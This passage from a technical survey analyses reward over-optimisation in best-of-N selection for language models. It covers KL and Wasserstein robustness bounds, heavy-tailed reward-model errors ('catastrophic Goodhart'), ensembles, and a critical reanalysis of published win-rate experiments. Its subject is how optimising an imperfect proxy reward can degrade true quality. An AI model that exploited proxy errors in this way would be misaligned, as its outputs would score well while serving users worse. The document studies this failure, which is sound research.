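Drawing more candidates brings Soft Best-of-N closer to π*, but even π* protects the user only if the proxy's actual error lies in the perturbation set or close to it. For the KL penalty, a developer can try to measure how close. The bound for errors outside S_β, written out in full, is

E_π[R*] ≥ E_π[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log E_ref[ exp((R − R*)/β) ],

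where the last term is the correction c from the derivation of the KL set, which is positive only if the error lies outside S_β.

### Measuring the correction

Suppose the proxy scores every response correctly except one, which has a reference probability of 0.001 and a score 10 points too high. At β = 1 the correction is ln(0.999 + 0.001 e^10) ≈ 3.14, and at β = 2 it is 2 ln(0.999 + 0.001 e^5) ≈ 0.275. The last column of this table assumes that every response has a true reward of zero.

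| β | Correction c | How often π* returns the overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.55 | almost always |
| 1 | 3.14 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 0.275 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.3% |

Under that assumption the expected true reward of π* is zero, yet at β = 1 the bound without the correction would put it at 3.14 or more. As β grows, c approaches the average error of 0.01, and as β falls towards zero, it approaches the largest error of 10.

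To estimate c, a developer measures the true reward of a sample of reference responses and averages exp((R − R*)/β) over them. Rare errors make this estimate unreliable. A sample of 128 responses misses the overrated one 88% of the time, and the estimate of c is then zero. A 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 responses. An audit that finds no overrated responses can still bound c if the developer assumes a limit on the size of any error. Suppose that 10,000 responses contain no overrating and that no error exceeds 10. With 95% confidence, overrated responses then have a total probability of at most 3 in 10,000, so c is at most about 0.09 at β = 2. At β = 1, the bound rises to 2.03. If the developer only wants a guarantee for the average over prompts, the 10,000 responses can come from 10,000 different prompts, because the logarithm is concave.

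A large c is a reason to distrust the guarantee, but selection may still work well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward changes no choices. A proxy equal to ten times the true reward ranks every response correctly, though its errors can be enormous. Overrating a terrible response by 10 points also does no harm if its score is still far below the others, but c counts that error in full. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares several ways a proxy can distort a gold reward. When the distortion affects the best responses, performance can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

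### Heavy-tailed errors

For some error distributions, no choice of β keeps c small. Suppose the example had two more responses, one with a probability of one in a million that scores 100 too high and one with a probability of one in a billion that scores 1,000 too high. At β = 2, c would rise from 0.275 to about 959, almost entirely because of the rarest response. At β = 20, the two smaller errors would add little to c, but it would still be about 586.

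If this pattern continued without end, c would be infinite for every β. Such an error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. The errors on a finite list of responses can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can follow the pattern far enough to make the guarantee useless.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One construction raises the total probability of all responses that score above a high threshold t to k/t, for a fixed k. This adds roughly k or more to the expected score. If the reference model exceeds the threshold with probability P, the divergence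 is about (k/t) log(k/(tP)), which goes to zero as t grows.

With P = t^(−3), k = 10 and t = 10,000, the new policy produces an extreme response one time in a thousand. It gains at least 10 points of expected proxy reward for a divergence of about 0.02. If P were e^(−t), a light tail, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 at any high threshold. Because the policy copies the reference model the other 99.9% of the time, its true reward barely changes unless the extreme responses are also extremely good. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law about measures that become targets. They proved that such policies exist but did not prove that training would find them. They think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

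They also studied an optimiser that accepts any response scoring above a threshold, which resembles BoN with a large N. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. Gui and colleagues worked out the corresponding limits for BoN when the true reward has a maximum. With independent normal errors, BoN approaches the highest true reward. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off between the average and the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average, though this can require a very large N. In their simulations with Student-t errors, the true reward had peaked and started to fall by N = 512 when the distribution had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it was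 still rising at 512. A pool of a few hundred responses therefore can't rule out heavy tails, although a decline that begins at N = 100,000 would not matter to someone who never draws more than 128.

An infinite c also overstates the danger for rules that pick from a finite pool of N samples. Such a rule returns any response at most N times as often as the reference model does. If underrated responses count as zero, its average loss from overrating is therefore at most N times the reference model's. For the single response with probability 0.001 and an error of 10, that limit at N = 128 is 128 × 0.001 × 10 = 1.28.

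### Light tails are not enough

Normal errors always give a finite correction. If the errors under π_ref have mean zero and standard deviation σ, then c = σ²/(2β), whether or not they are related to the true reward. That relation does affect whether more selection improves the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4 inside it. As the threshold rises, nearly all the accepted responses come from this noisy range. They give 0 as the limit of the average true reward, but it is actually 1, because within the noisy range a response with a higher true reward needs a smaller error to pass the threshold. Their point still holds, since the average would grow without limit if the error had the same variance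 but were independent of the true reward.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose variance depends on the true reward. If one level of true reward has the largest error variance, BoN converges to that level as N grows. When they made scores noisiest for the worst responses, the true reward fell by as much as 1.939 from its peak by N = 512, ending below the average of random selection. Rank accuracy was as high as 0.828 in one of the failing cases, so a good benchmark score would not have revealed the problem. This agrees with Yano and colleagues' account of right and wrong answers, in which the spread of the wrong answers' scores determines the outcome at large N.

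Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are in two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores very highly. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the expected reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35.

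These tests measured the distribution of R, but the premise is about the error, R − R*. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of the true reward, over-optimisation should not occur under the theory, yet it did occur in earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that real errors probably depend on the true reward, and that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

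Two years later, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) still described open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the absolute value of each proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from the reference. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, which weighs large probability ratios more heavily, gave a steadier relation between proxy and gold reward.

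Their transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it would not change any of BoN's choices. But it would drastically change SRBoN-KL's probabilities, and could raise c from a fraction of a point to millions. A developer who plans to rely on the KL guarantee should therefore choose the proxy's scale carefully. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the fraction of incorrect responses that score above each value. A curve that flattens out indicates a heavy tail.

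### Similar texts with different errors

The Wasserstein guarantee instead assumes that the proxy makes similar errors on similar texts. One wrong digit in a mathematical proof can violate this assumption. Suppose a correct proof and a copy with one digit changed have a cosine distance of 0.001, and the proxy gives both a score of 1. The true reward is 1 for the correct proof and 0 for the copy. The two errors differ by 1, so L_β includes this case only if β is at least 1,000. With β at 1,000, RBoN-WD subtracts 100 from the score of a response whose average distance to the other candidates is 0.1, and differences in a proxy reward that ranges from 0 to 1 have little influence on which response is selected.

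The larger set T_β doesn't solve the problem. It requires the sum Σ_j π_ref(j) max_i { ΔR(i) − βC(i, j) } to be at most zero, and any excess weakens the guarantee, just as c does for the KL penalty. If the reference model writes each version half the time and β = 1, the sum is 0.9995. The guarantee for sampling from the reference model is then almost zero, although that policy is right half the time. In the same case, the KL correction is 0.62, which leaves a guarantee of 0.38.

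If the proxy scores the two versions equally, selection does not make wrong answers more common. But if the proxy slightly favours the wrong version, scoring it 1.01, BoN returns that version whenever it is in the pool. RBoN-WD also returns it when the pool has equal numbers of each, because the two versions then have equal distance penalties.

Reward models do make mistakes of this kind. Gui and colleagues cite PRM-BiasBench, a 2025 test of models that score individual reasoning steps, in which fluent but corrupted steps could keep a high reward. Reward models can also make the opposite mistake, such as marking down a correct answer because it contains "I'm not entirely sure". The premise might be more reasonable for tasks where small edits rarely change the quality of an answer, such as writing a friendly email.

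### What the measurements can show

Ichihara and colleagues did not test either premise, and they list this as a limitation. When SRBoN-KL performed poorly, they suggested that the actual errors might have exceeded the theoretical limits. That is possible, but SRBoN-KL as they define it also counts π_ref twice, which could hurt its performance even if every error were inside S_β.

They did report two sets of correlations that may seem relevant. The gold reward here is the score from Eurus-RM-7B, an open reward model. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, and the other two datasets come from Anthropic's human preference data.

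| Dataset | Reference probability and gold reward | Length and reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | −0.224 | −0.877 |
| Harmlessness | 0.088 | −0.924 |
| Helpfulness | −0.097 | −0.854 |

Neither column includes the proxy, so we can't use these correlations to tell whether R − R* lies in any set. They would be the same whether the proxy was identical to Eurus, and so had no error, or scored at random, and so had large errors.

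The correlations are more informative about whether RBoN-KL's preference for probable text is useful in itself. On these datasets, more probable responses are much shorter and no better on average, so any benefit from the penalty has to come from limiting over-optimisation. Ichihara and colleagues argue that π_ref and the reward should ideally be correlated, and they use the weak correlations to explain SRBoN-KL's results. The robustness theorem does not require this correlation. We cannot tell from the length correlations whether the proxy's errors are largest on long responses, where S_β allows the largest errors.

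Their rank correlations between each proxy and the gold reward are closer to what the premise requires, and range from 0.09 to 0.75 over 15 combinations of dataset and proxy. For a rough estimate of c, suppose that under π_ref the two rewards are jointly normal with mean zero, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. The error then has variance 2(1 − ρ), so c = (1 − ρ)/β. The guaranteed value of π* before the correction is 1/(2β), and subtracting c leaves (ρ − 1/2)/β. On this estimate, the KL bound guarantees an improvement over the reference model only if ρ is above 0.5. Three of the 15 combinations meet that condition, all with the same proxy, RM-Mistral-7B. The actual improvement under these assumptions would be ρ/β, which is positive for all 15, so the bound is very conservative here. Rescaling the proxy would also change the threshold.

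Gui and colleagues measured the errors that matter most to BoN by comparing the accuracy of the top-scoring 1% of answers with that of all answers. With the Tulu reward model on the MATH-500 problems, the top 1% was 5.4 percentage points more accurate than average when Tulu was given both question and answer, but 3.1 points less accurate when it was given only the answer. Removing the question also reduced the best N from 64 to 4, and accuracy then dropped by about 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256. Replacing the question with a mask instead of deleting it made the decline statistically insignificant, so the failure depended partly on the format of the input. The top-1% comparison uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can detect a dangerous proxy whatever the scale, but it doesn't provide a value for c.

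### Using several reward models

A developer can build the assumed set from evidence about how reward models disagree, instead of accepting the set that a penalty implies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, trains several reward models and combines their scores. One method averages the scores. Another, worst-case optimisation, gives each response the lowest score from any of the models. That score is no higher than the response's true reward if at least one model does not overrate the response.

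This approach also avoids the difficulty with returning a single response. Taking the minimum for each response separately amounts to assuming a set in which every reward can be at its minimum at the same time. Randomising among candidates can't improve the guarantee over such a set, so the maximin choice from a pool is the candidate with the highest minimum score, which is the one BoN selects when it ranks by that score.

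The drawback is extra pessimism. In the two-response example from the beginning, the two possible sets of true rewards could be the scores of two reward models. Worst-case optimisation would then return B and guarantee a reward of 1, while a developer who believes that one of the two models is right about both responses could use the mixture and guarantee an average reward of 2.

An ensemble does not help against errors that all its members share. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found ensembles useful for best-of-N and for training, but noted that the members can share failure modes. The worst-case rule could do worse than the average when the ensemble was too small or its members too strongly correlated. Models with opposite length biases would make a better ensemble than several copies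 trained on the same preferences.

Hahami and colleagues connect the average and the minimum with a single formula. They treat the reward of each response as uncertain, with a distribution p, and replace it with

−β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

This is the worst expected reward when an adversary can change p, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence. As β grows, the value moves from the minimum towards the average, so raising β here means less caution about the reward model, the reverse of its effect on S_β. They use the same β in this formula and in the penalty on leaving the reference model, but acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

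Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 4 and two give it 0. The average is 3.2 and the minimum is 0. The formula gives 1.54 at β = 1 and 0.40 at β = 0.25. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to average − variance/(2β), which resembles a third rule in the ensemble paper. Using this simpler expression here gives 1.92 at β = 1, but −1.92 at β = 0.25, which is below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simpler expression as a default, because small ensembles provide little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. Their analysis is theoretical, and the result is only as good as the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty.

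*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the uncertainty one step earlier, in the preference labels. It defines a set of possible label sources around the one used in training and minimises the worst-case loss over that set. This loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to the size of the set, so robustness and regularisation coincide here too. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead changes the reward model itself, fine-tuning a proxy to give lower scores where it might overrate. Policies trained on the resulting reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas those trained on the original proxy needed the penalty.

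### The cost of caution

All these methods give up some reward when the proxy is accurate. If the proxy is exactly right in the three-response example, always returning C earns 1.8. The policy π* earns 1.42 at β = 1 and 1.32 at β = 10, barely more than the 1.31 from ignoring the proxy. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their maximin approach makes conservative choices that reduce performance when the proxy agrees closely with the gold reward.

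In the experiments with uncertain preference labels, the robust method fitted the true labels slightly less well than the standard one. As the labels moved from the true source towards the worst case, the robust method's loss stayed nearly flat, and it became the better method about 23% of the way there.

The right amount of caution may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared BoN with a more pessimistic rule on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using up to 1,024 candidates. BoN often over-optimised as N grew, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early and missed gains that were available when the proxy was reliable. The paper's method adjusts the penalty for each prompt according to how many candidates score close to the maximum, so it uses the distribution of the proxy's scores as a guide to how much to trust them. Two proxies can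 have identical score distributions and very different errors, so the adjustment works only to the extent that the distribution reflects the scores' accuracy.

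## What the decoding experiments found

Two papers contain most of the experiments on regularised best-of-N. Jinnai and colleagues compared RBoN-WD with BoN and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and Ichihara and colleagues then added the stochastic rules. RBoN-WD clearly helped when the proxy was weak but otherwise made little difference, and a KL penalty did not help. SRBoN-KL, the rule closest to the KL theorem, usually did worse than picking a candidate at random, probably more because of how the experiment computed it than because of the theorem.

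### RBoN-WD against BoN

Jinnai and colleagues used the 805 evaluation instructions in AlpacaFarm and 1,000 prompts from each of the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's preference data. For each prompt they sampled up to 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and they repeated the comparison with Dolly, a 3-billion-parameter model. They applied every selection rule to the same responses. The proxies were three open reward models, OASST, SHP-Large and SHP-XL. The gold model was Eurus-RM-7B, and its rank correlation with the proxies on AlpacaFarm was between 0.32 and 0.40.

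They tuned β on 1,000 development prompts per dataset, with Eurus as the judge. In most settings, RBoN-WD scored higher on Eurus than both BoN and MBR decoding. It scored lower than BoN on the proxy because BoN always selects the response with the highest proxy reward.

A smaller experiment links this advantage to over-optimisation. It used proxies trained on the first 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples in AlpacaFarm's training set and a larger gold model trained on all 9,600. When the proxy had little training data, BoN got worse beyond N = 32. RBoN-WD's lead over BoN was largest with many candidates and a poorly trained proxy. With the 4,000-example proxy, the two rules performed about equally. I find this more convincing than the main comparison because the advantage appears where BoN begins to fail. However, the proxies and the gold model learned from the same labels, so the experiment covers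 errors from too little data but not biases in the labels.

Other experiments replaced Eurus with different gold models. SHP-Large and SHP-XL have a rank correlation of 0.66, and when one was the proxy for the other, the best β was close to zero and RBoN-WD had little or no advantage. When the gold model was OASST or PairRM, whose correlations with SHP-Large are 0.29 and 0.20, the best β for SHP-Large was between 0.1 and 1. The right penalty for a proxy therefore depends on the true reward, so a developer cannot find it from the proxy's scores alone.

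Tuning β may not need much data. In an analysis after the main experiments, 10 development prompts were enough to find a β with which RBoN-WD beat BoN, and the scores changed little between 10 and 1,000 prompts. Someone without a gold reward model could perhaps collect human judgments for 10 prompts instead.

The KL penalty was less successful. Jinnai and colleagues write in the main text that RBoN-KL does not improve on BoN in most cases, and in an appendix they call its improvement over BoN "marginal".

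RBoN-WD may also be useful for producing training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. In the experiments, each pair came from 128 responses to the same instruction. The rejected response was always the one with the lowest OASST score, and the preferred response was chosen by RBoN-WD in one version and by BoN in the other. Mistral models trained on RBoN-WD's choices got higher average Eurus scores over three runs than those trained on BoN's. GPT-4o, which rated the trained models' answers to 300 prompts per dataset, also favoured the RBoN-WD version. It agreed with Eurus 71% of the time on AlpacaFarm and 75% on Anthropic's data. GPT-4o's ratings are some evidence that the gain is not specific to Eurus, though the paper has no human evaluation.

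### Comparing all the rules

Ichihara and colleagues used the same three datasets, with 128 responses per prompt from the same Mistral model. They added two proxies, PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B, and kept Eurus as the gold model. For each combination of rule, proxy and dataset, they tuned β between 0.0001 and 20 on 1,000 development prompts.

The experiments measure each rule's win rate against BoN, which is the percentage of prompts on which Eurus scores the rule's response higher than BoN's, with ties counting as half a win. A win rate of 50 means no difference from BoN. Each cell below gives the win rates for AlpacaFarm, Harmlessness and Helpfulness, in that order. RBoN-L is a rule based on length, explained later.

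| | OASST | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | PairRM | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Eurus | 0.39 / 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.29 / 0.09 / 0.38 | 0.35 / 0.14 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.62 / 0.60 / 0.75 |
| Random candidate | 20.5 / 26.7 / 23.6 | 30.3 / 52.7 / 23.7 | 29.4 / 46.3 / 15.1 | 27.1 / 28.0 / 23.3 | 3.0 / 7.1 / 0.8 |
| MBR decoding | 36.0 / 40.8 / 41.4 | 42.8 / 57.4 / 39.2 | 40.8 / 50.7 / 33.2 | 39.1 / 42.7 / 40.0 | 13.0 / 14.8 / 6.1 |
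| RBoN-WD | 50.6 / 52.1 / 52.5 | 50.2 / 62.2 / 52.4 | 49.0 / 57.1 / 50.1 | 50.7 / 50.0 / 50.1 | 49.9 / 49.9 / 49.9 |
| SRBoN-WD | 50.1 / 49.7 / 50.4 | 50.6 / 51.2 / 49.5 | 49.5 / 49.8 / 49.6 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 50.0 |
| RBoN-KL | 47.7 / 48.2 / 44.9 | 26.4 / 46.9 / 19.9 | 26.2 / 40.4 / 13.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 48.6 / 47.4 / 50.0 |
| SRBoN-KL | 12.6 / 20.5 / 13.4 | 20.9 / 42.3 / 18.5 | 18.7 / 37.1 / 11.8 | 28.0 / 30.4 / 24.3 | 4.7 / 5.5 / 1.4 |
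| RBoN-L | 52.0 / 52.2 / 52.7 | 50.3 / 54.8 / 49.9 | 50.2 / 54.2 / 50.8 | 50.1 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.8 / 51.6 / 50.2 |

The paper gives no error bars, but if the prompts are independent, the standard error of a win rate over n prompts is at most 50/√n percentage points. That is 1.8 points for AlpacaFarm and 1.6 for the other two datasets, so a 95% interval extends at most a little over three points either way. Ties make the standard error smaller, and a rule that often selects the same response as BoN has many ties.

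By that standard, only two of RBoN-WD's fifteen results are clearly above 50. Both are on Harmlessness, 62.2 with SHP-Large and 57.1 with SHP-XL, where those proxies have correlations of just 0.09 and 0.14 with Eurus. With SHP-Large, a random candidate did about as well as BoN there. The other thirteen results average 50.6. With OASST, RBoN-WD is ahead on all three datasets, and pooling them gives 51.8 with a standard error of at most 0.9, so a small real gain is plausible. With RM-Mistral-7B, the proxy closest to Eurus, RBoN-WD got 49.9 on all three datasets.

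This pattern matches the earlier experiments, but it isn't an independent replication, because the two papers have four authors in common and use the same datasets, main language model and gold model. Ichihara and colleagues did try other language models, and report that RBoN-WD also beat the baselines on AlpacaFarm with responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

RBoN-KL's tuned β was always the minimum, 0.0001, and the method's win rate never exceeded the 50 that β = 0 would have given. Even a β this small can penalise long texts heavily. With the log probabilities that Jinnai and colleagues report for one prompt, the penalties for the most and least probable of 128 candidates differ by 0.52 points. The two SHP models output a probability, so their scores presumably run from 0 to 1, and a penalty difference that large could easily outweigh them. This would explain why RBoN-KL did worse than random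 selection in all six tests with an SHP proxy but stayed close to BoN with most other proxies.

### Is the gain due to robustness?

A win rate above 50 does not show why the penalty helped. RBoN-WD favours candidates that resemble the rest of the pool, and these may simply be better responses. MBR decoding, which picks the most central candidate without using the proxy, had a higher win rate than random selection in all fifteen comparisons. On Harmlessness with SHP-Large, its win rate was 57.4. Jinnai and colleagues note that the MBR objective is useful on its own. The Wasserstein penalty could therefore act as a second quality score, which would raise the win rate even if the proxy's errors were far outside the perturbation set.

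SRBoN-WD provides a partial check because it uses the same distances without favouring central responses. Its win rates range from 49.5 to 51.2 and average 50.0. Ichihara and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to RBoN-WD's, which is true for most proxies but not for the two cases where RBoN-WD helped most.

They attribute SRBoN-WD's lead over SRBoN-KL to its constraint on the errors, but a simpler explanation is that SRBoN-WD was almost the same rule as BoN in eight of the fifteen cases. The tuned β in those cases was 0.001 or less, so the distance penalty could change a score by at most 0.002. Even so, a win rate of 51.2 on 1,000 prompts requires a different response from BoN's on at least 24 of them, which suggests that SHP-Large gives its top candidates nearly identical scores. They also report that SRBoN-WD's performance got worse as β increased.

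The clearest gains came from the deterministic rule, whose penalty also favours responses that Eurus tends to score highly. The stochastic version, which has the stronger guarantee, showed no measurable gain. These results do not rule out a benefit from robustness.

### A rule based on length

The last rule in the table, RBoN-L, returns the candidate that maximises

R(y) − β/|y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The penalty applies mainly to short answers. With β = 20, a 20-token response loses 1 point and a 200-token response loses 0.1. Ichihara and colleagues proposed the rule to counter the language model's tendency to give short texts a higher probability.

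RBoN-L was above 50 in twelve of the fifteen comparisons, at 50 in two, and at 49.9 in one. It averaged 51.3, compared with 51.8 for RBoN-WD, but it needs no embeddings. Pooling the three OASST results gives 52.3, about two and a half standard errors above 50. In the experiments, RBoN-L was also less sensitive to the choice of β.

The derivation of the rule starts with a distribution that gives each candidate a probability proportional to 1/|y|, then rewards the policy for its total variation distance from that distribution (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). It therefore adds a bonus for moving away from a distribution that favours short texts, which has little to do with staying close to the reference model. The robustness theorems instead subtract a penalty for moving away from π_ref.

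More likely, it succeeds because it corrects a difference between the proxy and the gold model. The correlation between length and Eurus score is between 0.07 and 0.11 over all candidates, but rises to between 0.24 and 0.28 among the five that OASST rates highest. A small bonus for length therefore tends to move the choice among these five toward the ones Eurus scores higher. People may not share that preference for length, since Eurus is also a reward model and could have a length bias of its own.

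Ichihara and colleagues argue that stronger correlations of this kind go with better results for RBoN-L. This holds for OASST but not in general. RBoN-L did best on Harmlessness with the two SHP models, where the top-five correlations are only 0.10 and 0.13. With RM-Mistral-7B on the same dataset, the correlation is 0.37 but the win rate is 51.6. The SHP models ranked Harmlessness responses so poorly that many changes to the ranking might have helped.

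A rule with no robustness theorem improved on BoN by about as much as RBoN-WD did. A modest improvement over BoN on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a rule works by protecting against worst-case errors.

### The SRBoN-KL results do not fit the formula

SRBoN-KL had a lower win rate than random selection in ten of the fifteen comparisons. Ichihara and colleagues offer two explanations, errors outside the assumed set and a weak link between π_ref and the reward, but these do not explain why the search failed to find a better β.

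The logarithm of SRBoN-KL's weight for a candidate is

( R(y) + β log π_ref(y) ) / β.

The numerator is the RBoN-KL score. At β = 0.0001, a candidate whose score is 0.001 below the best has a weight e^10 times smaller, so SRBoN-KL should make almost the same choices as RBoN-KL. On AlpacaFarm with OASST, RBoN-KL got 47.7 at that setting, while the tuned SRBoN-KL used β = 20 and got 12.6. With RM-Mistral-7B the figures are 48.6 and 4.7. Ichihara and colleagues tried 0.0001, so a search using the formula as written should have found a much better result. Double-counting the reference model cannot explain the discrepancy, because the weight already includes it.

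I can think of three possible causes, all of them inferences from the published numbers.

The SRBoN-KL program may have attached β to the reward instead of the penalty, as some papers do. Khalaf and colleagues' Soft Best-of-N, for instance, approaches BoN as its parameter increases. If the program used the weight π_ref(y) exp(βR(y)), then β = 20 would mean a penalty weight of 0.05, which is 500 times the value chosen for RBoN-KL. The most probable candidates, usually short ones, would win nearly every time. This would also explain why the search selected 20, the largest value available, in eleven of the fifteen cases. The other four all used SHP proxies, whose scores span such a narrow range that the choice of β would hardly matter. Ichihara and colleagues speculate that an even higher β might improve the results, which makes sense under the inverted convention but not under the printed one.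 Their notation is also inconsistent, since an appendix prints the SRBoN-KL objective without β.

**Numerical limits.** The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about e^(−744). If the average log probability in a pool is −1,854, as in the example from Jinnai and colleagues, a program that converts log probabilities to probabilities will round most of them to zero, so only the most probable responses can have a positive weight. The exponential of R/β, by contrast, overflows when R/β is above about 709. At β = 0.0001, this happens for any reward above 0.071, while at β = 20 it would take a reward of over 14,000. A direct calculation would therefore fail at small β, while at large β it would run without errors but return mostly short answers. As noted earlier, those log probabilities may be too extreme. With more ordinary ones, double precision would be enough,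 although single precision could still fail.

The tuning step might have optimised the wrong quantity, but this is less likely to be the whole explanation for SRBoN-KL's poor results. Ichihara and colleagues also tested the full range of β on the evaluation prompts and report that SRBoN-KL did poorly throughout.

The source code would probably settle the matter. Ichihara and colleagues wrote that they would release their code once a journal accepted the paper. The instructions for CyberAgent AI Lab's *Regularized Best-of-N*, the earlier paper's code, cover RBoN-WD and RBoN-KL but not the stochastic rules. Until someone repeats the experiment with a working calculation, I would not treat the SRBoN-KL results as evidence against the KL theorem. Soft Best-of-N would be a better test because it can use the same candidate pools without counting π_ref twice.

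### Drawing a candidate or taking the top one

The closest later comparison, in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), avoids both the double count and the very large penalties. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino treat the log probability under the reference model as an additional score with an adjustable weight. In the notation used here, their target policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^α exp(R(y)/β). Because the candidates already come from π_ref, the program weights them by π_ref(y)^(α−1) exp(R(y)/β). Setting α = 1 gives Soft Best-of-N, and setting α = 2 gives the same weights as SRBoN-KL.

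One experiment tested a version of this on the GSM8K maths problems, using four small language models and no separate reward model. One model wrote up to 200 answers per problem, and all four scored them by average log probability per token, which reduces the effect of answer length. The program used 200 problems with known answers to learn how much weight to give each model, and the remaining 1,119 problems were for testing. The table shows accuracy, averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200 answers.

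| Model writing the answers | One ordinary sample | Best single BoN baseline | Draw in proportion to weight | Take the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Taking the top-scoring answer was better than drawing one at random for all four models, although for Phi-3.5-mini the difference is within the reported error. RBoN-WD and SRBoN-WD differ in the same direction. This is also what we would expect from the earlier argument against randomising when the combined score is a reasonable guide to the true reward.

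The learned weights also cast doubt on a fixed preference for probable text. After the adjustment for how the candidates were drawn, the weight on the writing model's own score was about −1.0 for Gemma and −3.4 for Qwen2, but 16.0 for Qwen3 and 7.8 for Phi. With the negative weights, the rule penalised answers that were likely under the writing model. These weights are hard to interpret on their own because the four models' scores overlap, but RBoN-KL could not have learned them, since its β must be positive.

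### Why average win rate is a poor test of a guarantee

The theorems concern the lowest expected reward over many possible errors. Testing against one gold model shows the result for only one error per prompt, and a maximin policy may do badly on that error.

In the two-response example from the beginning, BoN always returns A, while the maximin policy returns A a third of the time and B otherwise. If the proxy overrates B, A is truly better, and the maximin policy's win rate against BoN is only 16.7%, all of it from ties. If the proxy overrates A instead, the win rate is 83.3%. The maximin policy has the better guarantee in both cases, 2 against 0, but an experiment with a single gold model would show only one of the two win rates.

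Win rate also doesn't measure the size of each difference. A rule that beats BoN by 0.1 on 60% of prompts and loses by 1 on the rest has a win rate of 60%, but its average reward is 0.34 lower than BoN's. The theorems are about average reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses BoN by win rate because pairwise comparisons are closer to how developers train and evaluate reward models. It proves that earlier methods are suboptimal by that measure, so the choice of measure can change which rule looks best.

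Tuning also partly explains results at or slightly above 50. A rule with an adjustable β can usually copy BoN by setting β close to zero, and the search chooses a larger β only if that raises the Eurus score on the development prompts. The search therefore uses information about the true reward that the theorem assumes the developer doesn't have. The comparison would be fairer if BoN could also use the same 1,000 prompts to recalibrate its proxy.

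Some experiments avoid part of the problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Yu and colleagues used such tasks to test a different penalty, and they also reported confidence intervals. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues controlled the proxy's accuracy directly by pairing a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an artificial proxy that picked the right answer to multiple-choice science questions at a chosen rate. As the proxy got worse, a rule that combined the two, with a proxy weight of zero or more, fell back to roughly the model's own accuracy of 63% to 66%. When negative weights were allowed, the rule could even use a proxy that was right less than 40% of the time, by avoiding the answers it picked. However, Wang and colleagues chose new weights for each level of proxy accuracy, using 200 questions with known answers.

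Testing the guarantee itself would require choosing β before varying the errors. Jinnai and colleagues already have much of the data needed, since they scored the same selections with several gold models. However, they tuned β separately for each pair of proxy and gold model. A worst-case test would keep one β for each proxy and compare the rules by their lowest average score across the gold models.

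## Guarantees proved directly for sample-based selection

Several papers analyse the sampling algorithm instead of an ideal policy over all responses. Most also replace the exponential condition behind the KL penalty with a different limit on the proxy's errors, such as a bound on their average square.

### Regret and coverage

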